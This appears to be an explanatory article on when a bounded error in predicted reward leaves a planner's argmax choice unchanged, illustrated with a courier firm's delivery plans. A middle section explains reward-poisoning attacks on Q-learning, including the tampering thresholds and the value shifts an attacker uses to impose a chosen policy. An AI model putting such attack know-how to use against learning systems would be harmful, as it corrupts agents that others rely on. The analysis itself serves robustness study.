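# When a bounded bias in predicted reward leaves the chosen action unchanged

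## What does it mean for a planner to act on a biased prediction of reward?

A program that plans by predicted reward estimates how well each of several options would turn out, then carries out the one with the best estimate. Robots choose movements this way, and some systems built on language models use it to choose one answer from several drafts. The estimates come from a model fitted to limited data, so they contain errors. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting so as to collect reward, deals with how these errors affect the choice. One of its simplest results is that if the errors are small enough, the program chooses the same option it would have chosen had it known the outcomes. How small they must be depends on how much better the best option is than the next best.

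*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind for teams of simulated robots and game characters. At each moment, a fixed policy (a network trained on recorded behaviour) proposes eight short sequences of moves for the whole team. A second network, the world model, simulates each sequence and predicts the reward at every step. The planner adds up the predicted rewards, chooses the sequence with the largest total, carries out only its first move, observes the result, and starts again with eight new sequences. Across 30 test settings, this earned on average 25.6% more reward than picking one of the eight at random, but in seven of those settings it did not raise the average return.

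The same pattern of predicting, ranking and choosing the top option is common across robotics, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes. Often the planner also adds an estimate of value to account for what happens after its predictions end. Value is the total reward expected from a choice and everything that follows it, often discounted so that later rewards count for less.

### Three delivery plans

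Suppose a courier firm's planner has three delivery plans to compare. Plan A would in fact bring a reward of 10, plan B a reward of 8 and plan C a reward of 5. The planner does not know these numbers. It has only its predictions, which might look like this:

| Option | True reward | Predicted reward | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 9.4 | −0.6 |
| Plan B | 8 | 8.7 | +0.7 |
| Plan C | 5 | 5.2 | +0.2 |

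An option is anything the planner can choose: a single action, a whole plan, a written answer. The true reward of option a, written r(a), is the reward it would in fact bring, or would bring on average where chance plays a part. Whether such a number captures what the firm or its customers want from a delivery is a separate question. The predicted reward, r̂(a), is the planner's estimate, and the planner acts on nothing else. The bias is the difference between them:

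b(a) = r̂(a) − r(a).

Here, "bias" means any error in the predicted reward, systematic or random, and a positive bias means that the planner overrates the option. Statisticians usually reserve the word for errors that persist on average, but a firm that sends its vans out on the wrong plan loses the same amount whichever kind of error caused it.

A bias bound, ε, is a number that the size of the bias does not exceed for any option the planner considers. The smallest bound for the table is 0.7, and 0.9 is a valid but looser bound. The argmax is the option with the highest score, and the word also refers to the rule of choosing that option. Plan A is the argmax of both columns, so the planner chooses correctly despite three wrong predictions.

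The gap, Δ, is the true reward of the best option minus that of the next best: 10 − 8 = 2. It doesn't depend on plan C or on the predictions, so a better predictor would leave it unchanged. Papers differ on how to define the gap when options tie for first place. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) sets it to zero. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) ignores ties and uses the smallest shortfall from the best reward that is greater than zero. If a fourth plan also brought 10, the gap would be 0 under the first definition and still 2 under the second. From here on, "gap" has the first, stricter meaning.

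Regret is the true reward lost by taking the chosen option instead of the best one. It is 0 for plan A, 2 for plan B and 5 for plan C. The smallest regret from a wrong choice is therefore 2, the gap between the best plan and the second best. In an example from Bubeck and colleagues, a cosmetics firm tests several formulas for a cream and then sells one of them. The firm's regret is how far the cream it sells falls short of the best one tested. Bubeck and colleagues prefer regret to recording only whether the choice was right, because that ignores how close a wrong choice came to the best. The claim about bounded bias concerns whether the choice is right. Where the claim applies, the planner chooses the best option, so its regret is zero.

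A planner carries out only one option, so it never observes the true rewards of the others, but a simulator can run them all. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) took sets of 64 candidate action sequences, ran every sequence from the same starting state, and compared the true cost of the top-scored candidate with the lowest true cost in the set. "Best" in their measure therefore means best among the candidates. Similarly, if the courier firm's planner is never given a fourth plan worth 15, it can't choose that plan, however accurately it predicts the rewards of A, B and C.

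A planner considers only the options that its search generates and compares by predicted reward. A weak search may look at a handful of proposals. A common stronger one, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of action sequences at random, keeps those with the best scores, draws the next batch from around them, and repeats. Zhang and Li ran it at two strengths, 5 rounds of 64 sequences (320 candidates) and 30 rounds of 300 (9,000 candidates). Other searches adjust a plan in whatever direction raises its score. Some planners also don't follow the argmax rule exactly. The ones that Zhang and Li studied carry out an average of the best-scored sequences, but they never score that average, so a bias bound on the scored candidates would not cover it.

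### Three things "accurate" can mean

Someone who reports that a reward predictor is accurate may be making any of three quite different statements.

Under a uniform bound, the size of b(a) is at most ε for every option a the planner considers. Theorists often assume a bound of this kind. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which offers a proof about AI systems that accept human correction, assumes that the learned utility lies within a fixed distance of the true utility on every possible history. Such a bound is hard to establish because it includes options that nobody has ever tried.

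An average bound guarantees only that the error is small on average when options come from a particular distribution, such as the one that produced the training data. Ordinary training is designed to reduce this average error. Zou and colleagues, for example, fit their reward model by minimising the squared difference between predicted and recorded reward, averaged over a fixed dataset. Now suppose the courier's predictor is exactly right about plans A and B but overrates plan C by 6. If C makes up one case in a hundred in the test data, the average error is only 0.06. The planner compares predictions of 10, 8 and 11 and chooses plan C, at a regret of 5. The regret is the same however rarely C appeared in the data, because the planner compares only the predicted rewards of the available plans.

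*Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021) compares worst-case error with average squared error, and treats it as partly an advantage that the average covers only the states and actions the data distribution visits. That is reasonable in statistics, but it is a problem for a planner that can go outside those states and actions. Other measures fall between the worst case and the average. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses one to analyse best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. The measure is an average error under the distribution of the language model's own answers, adjusted by a parameter β. At β = 0 it is the ordinary mean squared error, and it rises with β as large errors gain weight.

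A predictor can have a small average error by one measure and a large one by another. Two such measures are the mean squared error and how often the predictor puts a pair of answers in the wrong order. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that either can be small while the other is large. For example, if the predictions for the three delivery plans are their true rewards plus 100, every pair is still in the right order, but the mean squared error is 10,000. Conversely, when many options have almost equal true rewards, tiny errors are enough to scramble their order.

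Under a high-probability bound, the error is probably small, where the probability is over the data the predictor learned from. Such a bound can cover all plans together or each plan separately. "With 95% probability, every bias is below 0.9" is a uniform bound, and the claim about bounded bias then holds with at least 95% probability. "For each plan, with 95% probability, its bias is below 0.9" is much weaker, because the chances of failure can add up to 15% with three plans and 100% with twenty, so with twenty plans there is no guarantee that every bias is below 0.9 at once.

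*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) contains all three statements. It studies programs that sort objects into two classes by estimating a probability. An average bound limits the extra mistakes to at most twice the average error of the estimated probabilities. A high-probability bound at each point, where the chance of an error of δ or more falls off exponentially in δ², gives a better limit under suitable conditions. A bound on the worst-case error also gives fast rates.

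The claim under study needs the uniform bound, which test results alone do not establish, however good they are. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its world model, states, "A sampled reward discrepancy is not a uniform bound unless separately certified."

### The claim and where it comes from

Suppose every option's predicted reward is within ε of its true reward. If ε is smaller than half the gap between the two highest true rewards, the option with the highest predicted reward also has the highest true reward.

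For the courier firm, half the gap is 1, so the firm chooses plan A as long as each prediction is off by less than 1. The general requirement, ε < Δ/2, is called the half-gap condition, and a few lines of arithmetic prove that it is sufficient.

In reinforcement learning the gap is called the "action gap", a term from Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. Farahmand wanted to explain why practitioners kept finding that their programs performed almost perfectly while the underlying value estimates were still far off. In a single situation with two available actions, once the error drops below half the gap, the program picks the better action, and more accuracy doesn't improve its choice. He also simulated a walk along a chain of 500 states, letting the estimates improve over k rounds of computation. The largest error shrank roughly in proportion to 0.95^k, and the loss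 in performance roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k), which is nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. He then proved a theorem that relates the loss to how often small gaps occur.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) changes the rule that computes values so that inferior actions score lower, in order to widen the gap. Its motivating example is a program offered an endless supply of cake, where each slice brings an immediate reward and a one-in-two chance of ending up in a bad state for good. Abstaining is only slightly better, so an equally small error in the estimate can produce the worst possible behaviour. Kolomeytsev uses the gap to identify where errors could matter, since an error of Λ in the scores can change the choice only in states where the gap is 2Λ or less. The same arithmetic appears in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), on training language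 models to plan, where a reward model's score makes up at most half of the final reward. An error of up to η in the score then shifts each reward by at most η/2, so two answers keep their order if their rewards differ by more than η.

Classification theory has a closely related idea, the margin condition. Suppose an object belongs to class 1 with probability p and to class 0 otherwise, and treat the two labels as options whose reward is the chance of being correct. The rewards are p and 1 − p, the gap is |2p − 1|, and half the gap is |p − 1/2|, the distance from p to 1/2. Audibert and Tsybakov allow this distance to be small for some objects, but require the probability of meeting an object whose distance is above zero but no more than t to be at most C₀tᵅ, for constants C₀ and α, so close calls are rare when α is large. Farahmand borrowed the form of the condition and some of the technique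 for his own theorem.

One of the two premises behind the claim about the planner is that the best plan is worth more than the next best. If plan B had been worth 9.9, the tolerable error would have shrunk from just under 1 to just under 0.05, and with an exact tie no positive ε would satisfy the condition. An error above the limit could change the choice, but when the gap is small the planner need not lose much reward. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) points out that mistaking a nearly optimal action for the best one does little harm.

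The other premise is that the bias bound holds for every option the planner scores, which depends on the search as much as on the predictor. Zou and colleagues draw their eight candidates from a policy trained on the same recorded data as the reward model. This tends to keep the options close to the model's training cases, though even there a uniform bound isn't guaranteed. A planner that moves its proposals toward higher predicted scores over thirty rounds can move away from those cases.

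## Why is a bias below half the gap harmless?

Suppose the bias bound really does hold for every option the planner considers. Write a* for the option with the highest true reward and a for any of its rivals. If ε is smaller than Δ/2, then

r̂(a*) ≥ r(a*) − ε > r(a) + ε ≥ r̂(a).

The first inequality holds because the prediction for the best option, a*, can fall short of its true reward by at most ε. The middle inequality holds because the true reward of a* exceeds that of a by at least Δ, which is more than 2ε, so it is still larger after we subtract ε from it and add ε to the true reward of a. The last inequality holds because the prediction for a can exceed its true reward by at most ε. This is true for every other option a, so a* has the highest predicted reward and the planner chooses it.

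With ε = 0.9, the courier firm's prediction is at least 9.1 for plan A, at most 8.9 for plan B and at most 5.9 for plan C, so plan A has the highest prediction whatever the three biases are within this bound. The proof would also work for a million plans, provided that the best led the second best by more than 2ε, which becomes less likely as the number of plans grows.

*Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) applies the same inequalities to a program that learns over many episodes and always takes the action with the highest current estimate, with no bonus for trying unfamiliar ones. With high probability, the largest error in its estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. Once that error is below half the smallest gap, the program never again chooses an inferior action. Reaching that point therefore takes about four times as many episodes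 if the gap is half as large.

The result can also be proved by contradiction, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) do for a standard method of learning values in *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning*. Suppose every error is below Δ/2 and the planner still picks a wrong option. That option's true reward is at least Δ below the best option's, so its prediction is less than the best option's true reward minus Δ/2. The best option's prediction is greater than that same value. The wrong option therefore did not have the highest prediction, and the planner could not have picked it.

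This version is useful when the error is known only statistically. The choice can be wrong only if the largest error reaches Δ/2, so Li and colleagues can limit the probability of a wrong choice to 4/Δ² times the expected square of the largest error. For the courier firm, Δ is 2, so 4/Δ² is 1. If the square of the largest error averages 0.1 over the datasets from which the predictor might have learned, the firm has at most a 10% chance of choosing the wrong plan. This result depends on the error for the worst-predicted plan in each dataset, so a small error averaged over plans would not be enough.

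### Why half the gap and not the whole gap?

In *Descent Before Hardness*, a paper on which changes to a decision problem leave its best actions the same, Simas (2026) explains the factor of two. An error of a given size can lower the value of one action and raise the value of a competitor by the same amount, which shrinks the gap between them by twice the error.

A firm is choosing between plan A, which has a true reward of 10, and plan B, which has a true reward of 8. If the predictor underrates A by 0.9 and overrates B by 0.9, the predictions are 9.1 and 8.9, and the firm still chooses A. With errors of 1.1 in the same directions, the predictions are 8.9 and 9.1, and the firm chooses B. If both errors are exactly 1, both predictions are 9, and the choice depends on how the firm breaks ties. The firm's regret therefore jumps from 0 to 2 as the error passes 1.

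No weaker limit on ε would guarantee the same choice. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Swiss-Knife* for systems that choose among a language model's candidate continuations by reward score. If errors lower the top candidate's score by just over half the gap and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, the runner-up overtakes the top candidate. It also scores higher than every other candidate, since the others started no higher than it did and their scores haven't changed. So for any ε above half the gap, some set of errors within the bound changes the choice.

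Kolomeytsev finds the same threshold in a constructed range of situations. Each situation has two actions, and the gap between them grows steadily from zero across the range. The learned scores are too low for the better action and too high for the worse one, by the same fixed amount everywhere. The program therefore chooses the worse action wherever the gap is less than twice this error, and the better one everywhere else.

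### Which biases actually change the choice?

Both constructions push the errors on the top two options in opposite directions. Most errors do less damage than that, and a slightly different calculation shows how much less. A predicted reward is the true reward plus the bias, so the planner ranks a* above a rival a exactly when r(a*) + b(a*) is greater than r(a) + b(a). Rearranged, this is

b(a) − b(a*) < r(a*) − r(a).

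The right-hand side is the rival's true shortfall, and the left-hand side is how much more the predictor overestimates the rival's reward than the best option's. The planner chooses a* if the inequality holds for every rival, and chooses something else if it is reversed for even one. The half-gap condition is a special case, because when no bias is larger than ε, the left-hand side can't exceed 2ε, which is less than the gap when ε is below half of it.

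In the courier firm's original predictions, plan A had a bias of −0.6, plan B +0.7 and plan C +0.2. Plan B's bias was 1.3 higher than plan A's, which is less than plan B's shortfall of 2. Plan C's bias was 0.8 higher than plan A's, well below its shortfall of 5. Plan A therefore still had the highest predicted reward.

A constant bias of any size cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another, so adding 100 to every prediction doesn't change the choice, even though ε is then fifty times the gap. The constant can also differ from day to day. Simas gives an example with two actions and eight possible states of the world. In two of the states, action a pays 2 and action b pays 0, and in the other six both pay 0. He then adds 3 to both payoffs in two of the eight states, which changes the comparison from 2 against 0 to 5 against 3 in one and from 0 against 0 to 3 against 3 in the other.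 The best actions stay the same in all eight states. For the courier, a predictor that overrates every plan by 50 on wet days and underrates every plan by 20 on dry days would do no harm, as long as the firm compares only plans for the same day. Over several steps, the bias can change the choice, because different early choices may lead to situations with different biases.

Karmakar and colleagues argue that if a reward model scores refusals too highly, comparing candidates in pairs cancels the excess. This is true if every candidate is a refusal, because the bias is then constant. But if one candidate refuses and another answers the question, only the refusal gets the extra points, and the left-hand side of the inequality grows by the full amount.

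Partial cancellation is probably more common. Suppose plans A and B send the vans along the same motorway, and the firm's model underestimates motorway traffic. Much of the error then appears in both predictions and cancels when the planner compares them. Plan C avoids the motorway, so the error doesn't cancel, but plan C is 5 behind, so only a large error would change the choice.

If every bias has the same sign, the tolerable error doubles. When all biases lie between 0 and ε, the worst case is that the prediction for the best plan is exact and the prediction for another plan is too high by ε. The choice is therefore safe as long as ε is less than the whole gap, Δ. With an error of 1.9 on plan B alone, the predictions are 10 and 9.9, so plan A is still chosen. The same limit applies when all the predictions are exact or too low. More generally, the choice is safe whenever the largest and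 smallest biases differ by less than Δ. For instance, biases between 0 and 1.9 can be written as a constant of 0.95 plus an error of at most 0.95 in either direction. The constant cancels when the plans are compared, and the remaining error is below half the gap.

If the firm has a separate bound for each plan, errors on inferior plans can also be larger than those on the top two without changing the choice. The predictor might be accurate to within 0.9 for plans A and B, which resemble what the firm usually does, but only to within 4 for plan C. A single bound for all three would have to be 4, far above half the gap. But even if the predictor underrates plan A by 0.9 and overrates plan C by 4, the predictions are 9.1 and 9, so plan A stays ahead. Underrating plan C by any amount is harmless, because it only makes a bad plan look worse.

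So the half-gap condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is the best limit available if we know only ε, but it can be far too strict if we know more about the errors than that.

A large bias can also be harmless if it only changes the scale of the rewards. A predictor that triples rewards of 10, 8 and 5 gives 30, 24 and 15, with biases of 20, 16 and 10, and the order is still correct. This matters for language models because, as Karmakar and colleagues point out, a common way of training reward models fixes neither the zero point nor the unit of the scores. A bias bound in reward units therefore means little until someone chooses a scale. Scale errors can do harm when a planner adds scores from several predictors. With equal weights, a predictor whose scores vary ten times as much across the candidates as another's has ten times the influence on the ranking, so tripling one predictor's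 scores can change the choice even though tripling the total would not.

### What if several options tie for best?

Suppose the courier firm also has a plan D with a true reward of 10, so that the gap is zero and the half-gap condition can't hold. Even a tiny error can then determine whether A or D has the higher predicted reward. Either choice has zero regret, so the firm loses no reward, but it can no longer predict which plan it will choose.

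We can fix this by measuring the gap from the tied plans to the best of the rest, as Bubeck and colleagues do, which makes it 2 again. If ε is below 1, the original chain of inequalities holds with either A or D as a* and either B or C as the rival. Both A and D therefore still have higher predicted rewards than B and C, so the firm chooses A or D. Simas also requires a margin between the whole group of best actions and all others. His purpose is stricter than a planner's because he wants to know exactly which actions are optimal, and an arbitrarily small error can make one tied action look better than another.

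In proofs about average performance, ties need some care. Farahmand considers situations with two actions, where a tie means that both are best, so he can count the loss there as zero. With three or more actions, two can tie for best while another is worse. If the errors on the four delivery plans reach 1.1, the predictions for A and D can both drop to 8.9 while B's rises to 9.1. The firm then chooses B and loses 2, even though the gap, strictly defined, is zero. Kolomeytsev, whose results cover any finite number of actions, therefore keeps a separate term for the probability of an exact tie.

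### Can the planner check the condition itself?

The half-gap condition uses the gap between true rewards, which the planner cannot observe. In *Exploration via Exploitation*, for example, the number of episodes before the program stops making mistakes depends on the smallest true gap, so the program cannot determine when it has reached that point.

What the planner can see is the predicted gap, the highest predicted reward minus the second highest. Write â for the option with the highest prediction. If the predicted gap is greater than 2ε, then for every other option a

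r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − ε > r̂(a) + ε ≥ r(a),

and â is the true best. This is the original proof with true and predicted rewards exchanged, which is legitimate because "within ε" works in both directions. It requires no knowledge of the true gap, only a valid ε.

Suppose the courier firm knows that ε = 0.9 and its predictions are 10.3, 8.1 and 5.2. The predicted gap is 2.2, which is more than 2ε = 1.8, so the firm can be certain that plan A is best. With the original predictions of 9.4, 8.7 and 5.2, the predicted gap is only 0.7. Even with the tightest valid bound, ε = 0.7, the test requires a gap of more than 1.4, so the firm can't be certain that plan A is best, although it is. From what the firm knows, the true rewards could be 8.7 for plan A and 9.4 for plan B, since both are within 0.7 of the predictions.

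Failing the test is therefore no evidence that the choice is wrong. Kolomeytsev shows, in a proof about partly trained networks, that changing a set of scores can shrink the gap between two of them by at most twice the largest change in any one score. So the predicted gap is at least Δ − 2ε, and the predictions are certain to pass the test only if Δ is greater than 4ε. For the courier firm, that means an ε below 0.5. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, the firm is sure to choose the right plan but may be unable to confirm it. Predictions can also pass the test when the half-gap condition fails. If the two best plans had true rewards of 10 and 9.5, an ε of 0.9 would be too large for the half-gap condition, but predictions of 10.8 and 8.9 would still pass the test, and the choice would be correct.

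If the test fails, the planner may still be able to rule out some options. The true best option always has a predicted reward within 2ε of the highest prediction, because otherwise the same argument would prove that â was better. With the original predictions and ε = 0.7, the firm can rule out every plan predicted below 8.0. This eliminates plan C, so the firm can limit a trial run to A and B. If the firm also knows that its predictor never underrates a plan and overrates it by at most ε, a predicted gap greater than ε is enough to guarantee that â is best.

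All of this depends on ε being right, and the test can't detect when it isn't. Suppose the firm believes ε is 0.9, but its predictor, though exact for plans A and B, overrates plan C by 8. The predictions are 10, 8 and 13, so the predicted gap is 3, the test passes comfortably, and the firm chooses C, its worst plan. A larger unnoticed overestimate of the leading option makes the test easier to pass. If the predictor had overrated plan C by only 6, the predicted gap would have been 1 and the test would have failed.

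### What if the planner chooses at random?

So far we have assumed that the planner takes the option with the highest predicted reward. Some planners sample instead, choosing option a with probability proportional to exp(r̂(a)/τ). This rule is called softmax, and τ is its temperature. The lower the temperature, the more often the planner chooses the options with the highest predictions.

Under softmax, the odds of choosing plan A over plan B are exp((r̂(A) − r̂(B))/τ). Biases of at most ε can change the difference between the predictions by up to 2ε, so they can multiply or divide the odds by up to exp(2ε/τ). There is no threshold below which this effect disappears. Take τ = 1 and count only plans A and B:

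| Bias on plan A and plan B | Argmax choice | Argmax regret | Softmax chance of plan A | Softmax average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Plan A | 0 | 88% | 0.24 |
| −0.9 and +0.9 | Plan A | 0 | 55% | 0.90 |
| −1.1 and +1.1 | Plan B | 2 | 45% | 1.10 |

With a bias of 0.9, the argmax planner loses no reward, while the sampling planner chooses between the plans almost at random. Just past the threshold, the argmax planner loses 2 every time and does worse than the sampling planner, which does only slightly worse than before. Lowering the temperature makes softmax behave more like argmax. At τ = 0.1, with the same bias of 0.9, the sampling planner picks plan A 88% of the time, compared with almost 100% when the predictions are exact.

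Adding a constant to every prediction still makes no difference, because the constant cancels in the odds, but scaling every prediction now changes them. Tripling the predictions has the same effect as dividing the temperature by three, and with τ = 1 it would raise the chance of plan A from 88% to 99.8%.

Karmakar and colleagues regard the jump at the threshold as a serious fault in argmax selection, since an arbitrarily small bias can reverse the choice when the top candidates are nearly tied. They propose rating each candidate by comparing it with every other candidate, allowing for how uncertain each score is, and then sampling from the ratings by softmax. They prove that the probabilities then shift by at most a fixed multiple of the largest error. But that smoothness seems to come mostly from the sampling. A step in their proof implies that softmax on the raw scores shifts the total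 probability by at most ε/τ, whatever the number of candidates. And if all the scores are equally uncertain, the candidate with the highest pairwise rating is also the one with the highest score, so choosing the highest rating reverses at the same point.

The multiple in this bound also grows with the number of candidates. It is 3 for seven candidates under one of the allowed comparison formulas, when the temperature and uncertainty scale multiply to 1. The bound is then uninformative once the largest error reaches a third, because a probability can't shift by more than 1. Argmax has the stronger guarantee for a planner with a clear gap and a trustworthy ε, but softmax is safer when the gap may be small.

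The half-gap result can hold even when a program chooses some actions at random. The programs that Kolomeytsev studies follow the argmax most of the time and, with a small fixed probability, choose an action by a separate exploration rule. That rule doesn't depend on the program's scores, so it is the same for the biased and unbiased programs, and a bias below half the gap still changes nothing. Softmax is different because its probabilities depend on the size of the predictions as well as on which one is highest.

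The half-gap condition also guarantees only that the best plan stays first. Suppose the firm's planner passes its two top-scored plans to a manager, and a plan E has a true reward of 7.9. With ε = 0.9, plan A is certain to be on the list, but plan E can easily displace plan B. Lower ranks matter in the cross-entropy method too, because it generates each new batch from a group of high-scoring sequences. A bias too small to change which sequence in a batch scores highest can still change which others the method keeps, and so which sequences it evaluates next.

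## What happens when a small bias is repeated over many steps?

So far, each of the courier firm's plans has had a single predicted reward. When a planner adds up predictions over many steps, a small bias at each step can become a large error in the total. A bound on the bias in each step's reward is therefore weaker than a bound on the error in value.

Suppose each step's predicted reward is within ε of the true one, and the planner correctly predicts where each move leads. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives now, where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. The first step can then add at most ε to the error in a plan's value, the second at most γε, the third at most γ²ε, and so on. In total the error is at most

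ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

This limit holds for every policy, meaning every rule for choosing an action in each state. It therefore also holds for the best achievable value. Switching from true to predicted rewards lowers the value of the policy that is best under the true rewards by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the highest predicted value is at most that far below the highest true value. The same argument with true and predicted rewards exchanged shows that it is at most that far above.

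The one-step proof then works with values in place of rewards. The planner makes the best first move if the gap in value between that move and the next best exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ = 0.99. If the planner looks H steps ahead without discounting, each value can be wrong by up to Hε, so the gap must exceed 2Hε, which is again 200ε for 100 steps.

How strict this limit is depends on the options the planner is choosing between. If the courier firm must commit to running either plan A or plan B every day, the daily difference of 2 also accumulates. With γ = 0.99, the gap in value is 200, and the firm can tolerate a daily bias of just under 1, as before. But if it is choosing between a northern depot that would bring 10 a day and a southern one that would bring 9.98, the gap in value is only 2, and the firm can tolerate a daily bias of just under 0.01. If it underrates the northern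 depot by 0.011 a day and overrates the southern one by the same amount, it predicts 9.989 a day for the northern depot and 9.991 for the southern one, and permanently chooses the wrong depot.

### How much tampering can a learning program withstand?

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proves the same condition for a Q-learning program whose rewards an attacker alters while the program learns. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves one entry toward the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The attacker can see this table and change each reward by up to ε.

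If the program keeps trying every action and reduces its learning rate at a suitable speed, every entry eventually stays within ε/(1 − γ) of its correct value, whatever the attacker does. The program therefore settles on the best policy if ε is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap in any state. The proof doesn't depend on why the rewards are wrong, so it also covers errors from a faulty sensor or a badly fitted reward model.

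An attacker who wants one particular policy has to change the program's choice in every state where that policy differs from the best one, so the bias needed depends on the largest gap in value between the best action and the wanted one. If the bias limit ε is below (1 − γ)/2 times this gap, the attacker can't impose the whole policy, although the program may not settle on the best one either. If ε is above (1 + γ)/2 times the gap, the attacker can certainly succeed by raising the value of each wanted action by ε/(1 + γ) and lowering the values of its rivals by the same amount. The factor 1 + γ arises because shifting an action's value by x may require changing its reward by up to x + γx, since the value of the next state may have shifted too.

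With γ = 0.99, the upper threshold for a given gap is 199 times the lower one. Zhang and colleagues use a running example of a row of five squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns a reward of −0.1, and the attacker wants the program to keep walking into the wall at the left-hand end. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the move that reaches the goal earns 1 instead. From the leftmost square, heading straight for the goal is worth 0.458, and hitting the wall once first is worth 0.312. The gap is 0.146, the smallest in the row, so tampering is certain to fail below 0.0073 and can succeed above 0.139.

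Suppose a fixed bias overrates hitting the wall and underrates every other move by the same amount. Hitting the wall becomes the best policy only when the bias reaches about 0.108, roughly 15 times the lower threshold. The lower threshold is smaller because it allows for a bias that reduces the best policy's predicted reward forever, while the walk to the goal takes only four moves. The bias towards the wall must also offset the 0.1 penalty for each hit. For the two depots, however, the lower threshold is exact, because the firm's choice commits it to one of two separate futures, and the bias can have opposite signs in them indefinitely.

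In *When Can You Poison Rewards*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) limit the total tampering instead of its size at each step. Their attacker alters the rewards only when the program does something other than what the attacker wants. A program that learns well does so less and less often, so the total tampering can grow more slowly than the number of episodes. In the environments they study, the reward is a weighted sum of features, so changing the reward of one action also changes the rewards of others that share its features. For some target policies, no choice of weights makes the policy best while leaving its own rewards unchanged. The attacker then can't impose that policy with so little tampering, even on a standard learning program without special defences. A reward predictor with the same structure can't make every pattern of errors that a bound of ε would allow, so the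 bound alone may overstate the danger.

### When do repeated biases cancel?

A constant bias per step cancels only between plans of the same length. Suppose plan A takes four trips and has a true total reward of 10, while plan B takes seven trips and has a true total of 8. If the firm's model overrates every trip by 0.7, it predicts 10 + 2.8 = 12.8 for plan A and 8 + 4.9 = 12.9 for plan B, so the firm chooses plan B. The bias on each trip is less than half the gap of 2 between the true totals, but the accumulated bias on each plan is more than half. If the model underrated every trip by a constant amount instead, the bias would favour shorter plans.

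Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe how this can happen in reward shaping, where designers add rewards to speed up learning. A program that controls a bicycle gets a large reward for reaching a distant goal and smaller ones for staying upright. The small rewards can add up to more than the large one, and if turning toward the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. Similarly, a robot footballer that gets a reward for reaching the ball can collect it repeatedly without scoring.

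Other biases cancel even when they are large at each step and the plans differ in length. Suppose the courier's model scores every trip into the city centre 40 too high and every trip out of it 40 too low. A van that starts and ends its round at a depot outside the centre drives in as often as it drives out, so the biases add up to zero on any route. The firm still chooses the best plan, although the bias on a single trip can be 20 times the gap. But if a van could end its round in the centre, the model would score plans that end there 40 too high.

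Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this cancellation. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a whole course that starts at s₀, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that any final state has a potential of zero. Every course from the same starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policies remain the best. In the courier example, there is no discounting, the potential is 40 in the city centre and 0 elsewhere, and every round starts where the potential is 0.

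Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that shaping of this kind is the only change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, that is certain to preserve the best policy in every environment. This is consistent with the half-gap result, which allows any pattern of small biases but only applies to environments where the gap is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

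### What if the planner is rewarded for the means as well as the end?

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which the biases don't cancel. It has three states: the common state, with reward 0; the means, with reward −1; and the end, with a large reward M. The agent can move or stay. An attempt to move from the common state reaches the means only with a small probability p. A move from the means leads to the end, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The aim is to earn the highest long-run average reward per step.

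Suppose M is 100 and p is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end, then starts again. It earns 99 every 102 steps on average, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the predicted reward at the means is 5, one-twentieth of the prize, and the other two predictions are exact. The agent chooses among these policies:

| Policy | True average reward | Predicted average reward |
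|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 5 |

The agent goes to the means and stays there, and earns the lowest possible average reward. The prize is far larger than the reward of 5 predicted for the means, but the agent can collect the prize only about once in 102 steps, whereas the 5 is predicted for every step at the means.

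A bias of at most ε at each step can change a policy's average reward by at most ε. The half-gap condition therefore requires the bias to be less than half the gap in average reward between the best policy and the next best. That gap is 0.97, so the bias must be below about 0.49. The bias at the means is 6, which is small compared with a prize of 100 but more than 12 times this limit.

The condition is stricter than necessary here, because the only bias is positive and applies to a policy that is 1.97 worse than the best one. The choice changes when the bias exceeds 1.99, which is slightly above 1.97 because an agent that always moves also passes through the means once per round. At that point the predicted reward for the means is 0.99, less than 1% of the prize. For other values of M and p, the agent gets stuck once this prediction exceeds pM/(1 + p), so a predicted reward of M/20 is enough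 whenever p is below 1/19.

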